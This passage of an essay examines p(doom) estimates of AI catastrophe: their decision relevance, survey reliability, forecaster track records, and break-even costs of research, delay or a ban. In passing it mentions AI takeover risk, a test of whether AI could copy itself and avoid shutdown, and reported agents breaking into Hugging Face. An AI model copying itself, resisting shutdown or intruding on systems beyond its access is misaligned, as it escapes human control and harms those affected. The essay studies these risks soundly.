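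When people face several decisions, their p(doom) can fail to predict any of their choices. The next table describes four invented people who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and what each measure would cost. Ana's p(doom) is 5%, Ben's is 50%, and Clara's and David's are both 10%. Changes are in percentage points.

| Measure | Reduction needed to justify the cost | Ana and Ben expect | Clara expects | David expects |
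|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | 0.1 | 0.3 lower | 0.5 lower | no change |
| A year's delay in training larger models | 0.5 | 1 lower | 2 lower | 1 higher |
| A ban on open models | 0.5 | 0.2 lower | 0.1 lower | 2 lower |

Ana and Ben both support the tests and the delay and oppose the ban. Ben is far more worried, but mostly about problems that none of these measures would affect. Clara takes the same positions as they do. David opposes the tests and the delay and supports the ban, because he mainly fears criminals who download open models and expects a careless rival to catch up during any delay. Someone who saw only their p(doom)s would expect Ana and Ben to disagree the most, and Clara and David to agree.

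Yudkowsky makes the same complaint in a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He writes that people with the same p(doom) may have "wildly different models", and that one wants "action-conditional doom" instead. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, a question whose answer shows what they think the problem is.

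Readers of the post also found faults in his question. He didn't specify whose policy he meant, and a United Nations treaty is very different from a decision by one company. He also treated prevention as all or nothing, when most measures would only lower the risk. Two people with the same beliefs about AI could name different policies if one would accept a 50% risk and the other only 1%.

An estimate is more useful if it gives the risk under several courses of action. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under the plan with the most support and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. He recommends working mainly on the cases in between, including one where a small team inside an AI company has limited computing power for safety work. An average of his figures would hide a more than tenfold difference.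 But nobody can simply choose the safest plan, so the gap between 7% and 75% isn't the effect of any one decision.

### What the total still does

The total risk limits how much an action can reduce it. If the risk is 0.01%, as LeCun has suggested, no precaution can remove more than 0.01 percentage points. But this limit is set by the risk without the precaution, which may be well above a person's published p(doom). Christiano's 15% estimate for AI takeover, for example, already allowed for the prevention efforts he expected. Without them, he put the risk at about 50%.

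A high total risk also limits how much a gamble can add to it. The LessWrong post *Don't focus on updating P doom* argues that learning whether p(doom) has gone up or down doesn't help anyone make a decision. One reader replied that he would act very differently if his p(doom) were below 20%, and another observed that a chess player takes more risks in a losing position. Suppose a drastic policy is equally likely to lower the risk by 20 percentage points or raise it by 20, within the limits of 0% and 100%. If the risk starts at 50%, the two effects cancel out on average. If it starts at 95%, the policy can add only five points, so on average it lowers the risk by 7.5 points. If it starts at 5%, the policy can remove only five points, so on average it raises the risk by 7.5.

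The total risk also matters because, as in Bostrom's model, someone who thinks survival is unlikely expects to lose less by postponing AI's benefits. Ana and Ben could therefore disagree about a delay even if they expected it to lower the risk by the same amount.

People often have a better idea of what fraction of a risk they could remove than of how many percentage points, so they need the total risk to work out the effect. Suppose a foundation can spend a sum on AI, where it would remove a hundredth of the risk, or on pandemics, where it would remove a fifth. If the pandemic risk is 0.5%, spending on pandemics would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. Spending on AI would lower a 5% risk by only 0.05 points, which makes pandemics the better choice, but it would lower a 50% risk by 0.5 points, which makes AI the better choice.

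This example counts against part of *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*. The post argues that even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century would make AI the largest existential risk, so the exact figure between 1% and 99% matters little. But as one reader of the post pointed out, more work on the largest risk doesn't necessarily do the most good.

Another reader, who works on setting priorities, would rather have a robust and widely believed estimate of the risk than billions of dollars to reduce it. He thinks the estimate could show whether some policies help or harm, such as racing to build AGI before a rival. In his example, racing lowers the rival's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and the rival's victory would be a quarter as bad as extinction, so the benefit equals a five-point cut in extinction risk. But haste also makes an accident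 that causes extinction 50% more likely. If that risk starts at 4%, haste adds two points and racing is worthwhile, but if it starts at 40%, haste adds 20 points and racing is a terrible idea.

Many real disputes don't depend so clearly on the total risk. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* asks for examples of decisions that such estimates change. Its writer couldn't tell whether the rise in Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to more than 10% had changed any of his recommendations.

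### The same push from different starting points

Yudkowsky has suggested judging efforts by how far they shift the log-odds of survival, which avoids having to agree on a starting figure. The log-odds of a catastrophe with probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

A measure that lowers the natural log of the odds by 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. At a 50% risk, the odds fall from 1 to 0.905, which corresponds to a risk of 0.905 / 1.905, or 47.5%. The table shows the effect of the same shift at other starting risks, and how many expected deaths it would prevent among 8 billion people if the catastrophe were extinction.

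| Risk before | Risk after | Reduction in percentage points | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.09 | 7.5 million |
| 5% | 4.55% | 0.45 | 36 million |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 | 200 million |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.10 | 8.3 million |

The measure does over five times as much good at 50% as at 5%, and about 24 times as much as at 99%, so people who are nearly sure of either outcome have the least to gain from it. All four might still support it, because if a life is valued at $10 million, even the reduction at 99% is worth about $10,000 to each American.

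Someone who is unsure how high the risk is has to calculate the measure's effect at each level she considers possible, then average the results. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 99%, which makes her p(doom) 74.5%. The measure would lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points if it is 50% and by 0.1 points if it is 99%, for an average of 1.3 points. Applying the same shift in log-odds to 74.5% would overstate the reduction, at 1.9 points. Nearly all of the expected reduction comes from the 50% case.

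A real measure may not shift everyone's log-odds equally. A person whose P(doom) is 99% may believe that if one safeguard held, something else would kill everyone, in which case the measure would barely change their estimate.

### Whether to build it at all

When the decision is whether to build superintelligence at all, the effect of the action is nearly the same as the total risk. Superintelligence couldn't kill anyone if nobody ever built it, so the AI risk that comes from building it is the whole of P(catastrophe | superintelligence). Bostrom's break-even risk and Growiec and Prettner's threshold both concern this choice.

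Cowen would subtract any danger that AI removes, but AI can't remove more danger than other threats to humanity's survival pose. If those threats added up to 2%, AI could remove at most two percentage points, so an AI risk of 5% would raise the total by at least three. His belief that AI lowers the overall risk therefore requires either a low p(doom) or a high estimate of the risk without AI.

The marginal argument can set this comparison aside only if somebody has already settled that AI will go ahead.

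### Is development inevitable?

In 2026, AI companies showed that they could stop some of their own work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

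Individual companies can evidently pause at times despite competition, but AI development as a whole continued during these pauses. Reuters reported that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, in the same week as OpenAI's September pause.

Some company leaders also asked for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to match this. Unlike coordination, admitting evaluators doesn't require other companies to agree.

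President Trump declined to impose a slowdown. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and that he and leading technology companies had signed a voluntary accord for the companies to police themselves. Events have only partly supported Cowen's doubts about international agreement. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed that month to hold talks on AI, but talks are still far from a limit on development.

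Amodei has to plan around the government's refusal, but for Trump it is a choice. "We're not going to stop AI" can therefore be a sound assumption for an engineer deciding where to work but a poor one for a president, who could change the law.

Suppose five companies are building advanced AI. If one stops, the others take its place and the risk falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but if all five stop, it falls by ten. Each company would be right to think that stopping alone would achieve little, and all five may continue for that reason. Their separate effects add up to one point, a tenth of what they could achieve together. A government with authority over all five could choose the ten-point reduction, and so could the companies if they can reach an agreement they all trust.

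Believing the assumption can also help make it true. Each company might be willing to slow down if it expected the others to, but keep going because it believes they won't. An executive who says his rivals will never stop also gives them a reason to think he won't. For example, Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

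Saying the opposite wouldn't be enough, because a company that slows down in the mistaken belief that others will follow may be overtaken by a less careful one. Evaluators could help if they let each company check what the others are doing. Neglecting safety research in the hope of a ban that never comes would also be a mistake, and Cowen's question is still a good one for anyone in that position.

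A person who is unsure can weigh each possibility by its probability. If she gives a joint slowdown by the five companies a 5% chance and thinks her campaign could raise that to 8%, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points on average. That is more than one company would achieve by stopping alone, even though she still expects no joint slowdown.

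## Whether the elicited numbers are reliable

Researchers can't check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, but they can test its reliability in other ways. A bathroom scale that shows 60 kilos and then 90 when the same woman steps on it again is unreliable, whatever she weighs. Researchers have run similar checks on p(doom) by changing the wording of the question, comparing groups of respondents, having people who disagree debate for weeks, and measuring how well the same people forecast nearer events.

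### Changing the wording

The three versions of AI Impacts' 2023 extinction question gave medians of 5%, 5% and 10%. This twofold difference is small compared with the disagreement among the researchers surveyed. But all three versions asked for a percentage and described the same outcome, so the team had not varied the question much.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey alongside its 2022 tournament in which 912 college graduates estimated various risks as percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

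| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

This gap is slightly smaller than the six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) that people sometimes cite, but it is still too large for any reasonable person to hold both beliefs at once.

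The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. Either could have a large effect. People filling in a percentage tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Someone who has just read the example about the baby only has to judge extinction less likely than that to give an answer below 1 in 10 million.

Most of these people probably had no number in mind beforehand. They may have thought that extinction was possible but very unlikely, and picked a number that seemed to fit. Their view of how AI compares with other dangers changed much less between the two surveys. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause in the first survey and half of it in the second, although a ratio of medians is only a rough measure.

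The institute tried this only on the public. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, and many of the experts already had settled views, so both groups would probably change their answers less. But if the "1 in X" form lowered the experts' 3% by even a factor of a thousand, the result would be 1 in 33,000. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

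Surveys can give very different impressions of public concern about AI depending on whether they ask open questions. In a study cited by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI when asked to name threats to humanity in their own words. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither figure is wrong, because people can sincerely agree that a danger matters without having thought of it themselves.

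### The error in the LEAP report

Even a carefully worded question can go wrong when people read or report it as a different one. This happened with the LEAP panel's 23% figure for rapid AI progress by 2030. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions:

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common answer in 2030?
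3. What percentage of the panel will answer "rapid" in 2030?

The survey asked question 3, but the report's main text presented the results as answers to question 1, and a footnote described question 2.

The same beliefs can give three different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common answer if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her answer to question 2 is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. For question 3, she expects 85% of the panel to answer "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. LEAP scores the answers by squared error, so her best answer is the weighted average, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%.

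Working backwards is more worrying, because if she held the same views about the panel and answered 23% to question 3, she would think rapid progress only about 5% likely. But many respondents probably answered question 1 by mistake, so nobody can now tell what the 23% measures. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread it.

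The institute corrected all three passages where the report misdescribed the question but said the mistake had little effect on the main findings, and titotal accepts that. He would first ask experts for their own probability, then add a question that someone can score. LEAP's catastrophe forecasts don't depend on the 23%, but the episode shows how easily specialists can misread a question or misreport the answers.

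### Who answers

A survey can misstate researchers' average estimate of AI risk if worried researchers are more or less likely to reply than others. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are very worried and put the risk at 50% on average, while the other 800 put it at 5%. The average for all of them is 14%. If 60 of the worried researchers and 90 of the others reply, the response rate is 15%, the same as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the average answer is 23%. If worried researchers were less likely to reply, the survey would understate the average. The replies alone don't show which has happened.

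Grace has ruled out this bias among people who started the survey. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. The medians would still be 5% even if the least worried people were the ones who dropped out or skipped an extinction question. But this calculation can't account for the 85% who never replied.

The Persuasion Tournament had a selection problem too. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore reflect their social circles rather than their knowledge of AI.

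The audience at Harvard in March 2026 is a more extreme case of self-selection. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing Nate Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their estimates averaged 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the organisers told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The organisers also offered seven ranges instead of a blank space, so someone who would have written 0.001% had to choose "under 5%", which counted as 2.5%.

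*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also measures what the evening did to people's estimates. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their average estimate rose to 56.9%. Newcomers changed their minds most:

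| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The two men on stage wrote the study, which had no comparison group. Some people may have given the answer they thought Soares wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Even if we take the results at face value, an hour of argument and discussion added only about six percentage points, while the audience had started 34 points above the researchers. The makeup of the audience therefore seems to have affected its estimates much more than the event did.

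How much AI specialists worry may also depend on which ideas they have encountered. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Their answers clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. AI safety researchers' average agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" was 1.3, compared with 2.9 for academics.

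Field found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least worried people were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them. Most of the ten or so safety researchers came from a fellowship in the field, so they were likely to be both worried and well read. In the Harvard audience, familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event.

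Field's survey results also show that a general opinion about AI risk reveals little about someone's p(doom). 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's four months of discussion had no material effect on either side's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive attempt, the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential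 catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the discussion. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but they thought a yes had only about a 1% chance. A no would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%, so they expected to learn very little from the answer.

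Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that resolving one of the best cruxes would on average close 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research or from a war between major powers, because such a war might speed up investment in AI. The sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power. Most of the usual topics of debate, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, mattered little to either side.

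The groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at the thinking involved in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

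Severe harm in the third row includes large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics mostly thought that the world changes slowly, that killing everyone is hard, and that society would respond to danger, though they didn't expect humanity to keep AI under control forever. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for many large mammals when humans spread across the world. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A few years of news about AI won't settle these disagreements, because they are about how to think about the future.

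The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, and found the concerned ones through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, so the gap is not a fair measure of disagreement among experts in general. But if two careful groups can't get closer than 0.12% and 20%, an outsider has to decide how much to trust each, and her own p(doom) depends almost entirely on that choice. Her estimate is about 10% if she trusts them equally, and about 2% if she gives the concerned group only a tenth of the weight.

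### The forecasters' record

She might choose by looking at who has been right before. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds almost no difference in overall accuracy between the superforecasters and the experts, and no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

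The typical individual also didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The absence of a correlation is weak evidence, however, because there were only 38 questions and many of their outcomes were related.

Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The standard AI tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY cover mathematics problems, exam questions in many subjects and reading comprehension, respectively.

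| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same improvements in AI probably explain all four results. Counted as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by only about three to one, roughly the ratio on each question. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to one.

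The experts were not better at predicting technology in general. Both they and the superforecasters expected too much progress on clean hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for carbon removal in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. These were experts in subjects other than AI, but their record is a reason not to assume that whoever predicts more change is right.

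Lists of failed forecasts can also mislead if they include only events that have already happened. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) explains why. Suppose seismologists correctly give each of 100 faults a 30% chance of a large earthquake within 30 years. After three years, three or four of the faults will have had one. Someone who checks only those faults will see that every earthquake given a 30% chance happened, and will wrongly conclude that the seismologists underestimated the danger. The Olympiad forecasts may look worse than they should for the same reason, since they could be scored early only if the result came early. Forecasts of test scores on a fixed date are a fairer check, because they are counted whether the test scores turn out high or low.

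More recent forecasts have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies one clear miss among the tests it covers, on Cybench, a cybersecurity test for which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on tests of AI capabilities, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how prominent AI would become as a public issue.

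Astral Codex Ten is more critical, and says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One explanation is that the forecasters made one large mistake rather than many separate ones, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. Another is that the usual method of starting from past frequencies works badly for AI, and that people did better by trusting a general theory about how AI improves with more computing power. If so, AI forecasters may share this weakness with human ones, and their low estimates of catastrophe deserve less trust than their success on ordinary questions suggests.

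Forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its danger. The sceptics in the collaboration gave a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Their estimate is low because they expect people to survive such AI, and an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence about whether people would.

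Faster progress could raise the risk in another way, by leaving less time to prepare. LEAP's experts thought a global catastrophe was about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Someone who agrees should become more worried when AI improves faster than expected. But that worry depends on a further belief about how speed affects safety, which none of the scored questions has tested.

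### Saving and investing

Another way to test a belief is to see whether people act on it. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this test to real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). Investors would save less if they expected AI to kill everyone soon, because they would not live to spend the money, or if they expected it to make everyone rich, because they would need the money less later. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. The economists argued that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome soon.

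A standard formula shows how strong this evidence is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (risk aversion × growth in consumption).

If impatience (how much people prefer to have things sooner) is 1% a year, growth is 2%, risk aversion is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. A 10% risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years raises it to about 4%, which investors might notice. A 20% risk spread over the rest of the century adds only about 0.3 points, and a 5% risk over a century adds 0.05. Interest rates move by much more than that for ordinary reasons. Growth of 10% a year would raise the rate from 3% to 11%.

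Interest rates are therefore much better evidence of whether investors expect an economic boom than of whether they expect a catastrophe. They are some evidence that belief in a high risk within a few years is not widespread among investors, but they can't show whether investors put the risk this century at 5% or at zero. Investors may also be wrong about AI, as the forecasters were.

According to Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Tyler Cowen has been asking individuals who worry about AI to turn their fears into predictions that investors could use. Yglesias replies that most of the investment advice he has heard from them is optimistic, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. They believe that AI will become extremely powerful and that it might then kill everyone. The first belief matters most to an investor, because no investment pays out after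 extinction. A worried person and an AI enthusiast may therefore buy the same shares, while someone who thinks AI is a bubble should bet against those shares.

This is a good answer about which shares to buy, but a less complete one about how much to save. Suppose a woman has $100,000 to spend over two decades, earns no interest, and gets the same benefit from each doubling of her spending in either decade. If she is sure to survive, she should spend $50,000 in each. If she has a 20% chance of dying before the second decade, she should spend about $55,600 in the first. Someone who says 20% should therefore save somewhat less, but the difference is small enough to be hidden by other reasons for saving, such as children or an insecure job. Ordinary saving is much harder to reconcile with a belief that everyone will almost certainly be dead in ten years.

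Yglesias admits that it is "a little embarrassing" for people worried about AI that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism about it. Their investments therefore can't show whether they are right about the danger, though that doesn't mean they are insincere.

### What precision the numbers can bear

The difference between estimates of 3% and 5% means very little. A change in the question's wording doubled the median answer among AI researchers, and because people tend to choose round numbers, an answer can also double with little change in belief. Decimal places are useful only for very small estimates, where they distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

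Even the order of magnitude is in dispute. The collaboration's medians of 0.12% and 20% come from people who had spent weeks on the question, and so far neither debate nor their forecasting records give much reason to prefer one to the other. A careful reader could reasonably settle on a number between them or outside that range, because both medians are opinions, not measured limits. The public's answers of 2% and 1 in 30 million don't settle the order of magnitude either, since the same people gave both.

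Comparisons are more reliable when the same people answer the same kind of question. If a panel says that rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely as slow progress, an error that inflates both figures by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. Repeating a question with the same wording can also show that a profession has become more worried, if similar people reply each time. The surveys can therefore support an argument for a policy that holds at both 0.1% and 20%, but not one that requires the risk to be above 3%, because they can't establish that it is.

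## How far the best decision depends on the number

Some precautions are worth taking whether the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%, so people who disagree that widely can still agree on them. Others make sense only near the top of that range. A decision-maker can tell them apart by working out how high the risk must be for each precaution to be worth taking.

### The break-even probability

A precaution is worth taking if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the cost. If the precaution removes a certain share of the risk, the reduction is p(doom) multiplied by that share. Cost and benefit are then equal when p(doom) equals

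break-even probability = cost / (loss × share of the risk removed).

P(doom) here has to be the risk if nobody takes the precaution. In the calculations below, the catastrophe is human extinction.

Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Charles Jones's modelling supports spending at least 1% of US GDP on reducing the risk from AI. GDP is about $86,000 per person, so 1% is $860. Suppose Americans pay this once and value a life at $10 million, the figure their government uses in safety rules.

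| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability | Net gain per person if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.086% | $29,140 |
| A hundredth | 0.86% | $2,140 |
| A thousandth | 8.6% | −$560 |

If the money removes a tenth of the risk, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is more than four times the break-even level. If it removes only a thousandth, even the AI experts' 3% is below the break-even level.

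The programme's effectiveness matters as much as the probability, because the formula multiplies the two. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects the programme to remove a tenth of it should be willing to pay up to $10,000, and so should someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects it to remove a hundredth of that risk.

### Three options at four levels of risk

Drastic measures have much higher break-even points. Suppose people must choose one of these options, with costs and effects invented for illustration:

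- Safety research and testing costs $860 per person and removes 10% of the risk.
- A delay of a year or two, which developers use for safety research, costs $40,000 per person in postponed benefits and removes 30% of the risk.
- An indefinite ban costs $1.5 million per person in lost benefits and removes 90% of the risk. The other 10% allows for somebody breaking the ban.

The table shows each option's net gain per person, compared with doing nothing.

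| P(doom) | Research and testing | Delay | Ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $140 | −$37,000 | −$1.49 million | Research and testing |
| 1% | $9,140 | −$10,000 | −$1.41 million | Research and testing |
| 10% | $99,000 | $260,000 | −$600,000 | Delay |
| 50% | $499,000 | $1.46 million | $3 million | Ban |

At all four levels of risk, research is better than doing nothing. The best choice changes from research to delay at a risk of about 2%, and from delay to a ban at about 24%. Someone who is sure the risk is between 3% and 20% can therefore choose the delay without narrowing her estimate. But the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, with medians of 0.12% and 20%, would make different choices from each other even if they agreed on every cost and effect.

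These switching points depend heavily on the invented figures. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, a two-year delay costs each person about $155,000 more, and the switch from research to delay rises from 2% to nearly 10%. The table also includes the full cost of a ban at every level of risk, but if AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, a ban gives up only about half of the expected benefits. Allowing for this lowers the switch to a ban from 24% to about 20%.

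The share of the risk that a delay removes could also be very different from 30%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company during the 18 months in which its systems go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the risk of permanently losing control of AI is 75%. In one alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the company can repeat that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

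If the delay in the table removed as much of the risk as in this scenario, about 89%, it would be the best choice at any p(doom) above 0.5%, and the ban would never be the best choice. But Gan takes the scenario's figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In this model, a slowdown with no extra safety work could increase the danger, because each advance would be as risky as before and people would spend more months living with the dangerous systems.

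The effect of a delay also depends on what rivals do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models how bad losing control of AI must seem to each of two countries, one ahead and one behind, before it would stop racing. Each country's threshold depends on whether its rival also pauses. In one outcome, the leader pauses for fear of a catastrophe while the other country races to catch up. If a rival's progress meant that the delay in the table removed only 3% of the risk, the delay's break-even point would rise from 1.3% to 13%.

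### When a better estimate is worth having

A better estimate of p(doom) is useful for a decision only if it could change the choice. Suppose a minister who accepts the table's figures thinks the risk is either 5% or 15%. The delay is best at both levels, so she would gain nothing by finding out which is right.

Now suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. Her average is 15.5%, so the delay is still her best choice, with an expected net gain of $425,000 per person. If she could learn the true risk first, she would choose research at 1%, for a gain of $9,140, and a ban at 30%, for a gain of $1.2 million. These gains average about $605,000, so knowing the true risk is worth about $180,000 per person, the difference between $605,000 and $425,000.

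A real study would sometimes be wrong. If it were right 60% of the time, a result of "30%" would raise her estimate only to 18.4%, and a result of "1%" would lower it only to 12.6%. She would choose the delay either way, so the study would be worth nothing to her even though it changed her p(doom). A study would have to be right about 80% of the time to change her choice. One that was right 90% of the time would be worth about $83,000 per person.

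Research on AI risk falls far short of that standard. In the adversarial collaboration, settling one of the best questions would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. For a choice like the minister's, it may be more useful to study how much of the risk a delay would remove. If she learned that a rival's progress would cut the delay's effect to 3%, she would choose research and testing instead. At her average risk of 15.5%, research and testing would then gain about $154,000 per person, compared with $6,500 for the delay.

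She can also act before the results come in. Safety research is worth funding at both 1% and 30%, and she can lift a delay if the danger turns out to be small, whereas nobody can undo the launch of a superintelligence that kills everyone. Letting development continue while she waits for a better estimate is therefore also a decision, and in this example it is worse than delaying development while she waits.

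### Many measures or a ban

William MacAskill thinks the right strategy is much the same across a wide range of probabilities. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", with 1% to 40% as an example. His own figure is between 1% and 10%. He recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of pursuing many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI development when AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly.

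The break-even formula supports him on cheap measures. Suppose there are ten, each costing $860 per person and removing 2% of the remaining risk. Even the tenth is worth taking if the risk starts at about 0.5% or more, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% should both want all ten.

They could still disagree about whether to add a ban. The ten measures together lower a 1% risk to 0.8% and a 40% risk to 33%. With the table's costs, a ban would then be a bad choice for the person who started at 1% and a good one for the person who started at 40%. Someone who knew only that the risk was within MacAskill's range could therefore decide on the cheap measures, but not on a ban.

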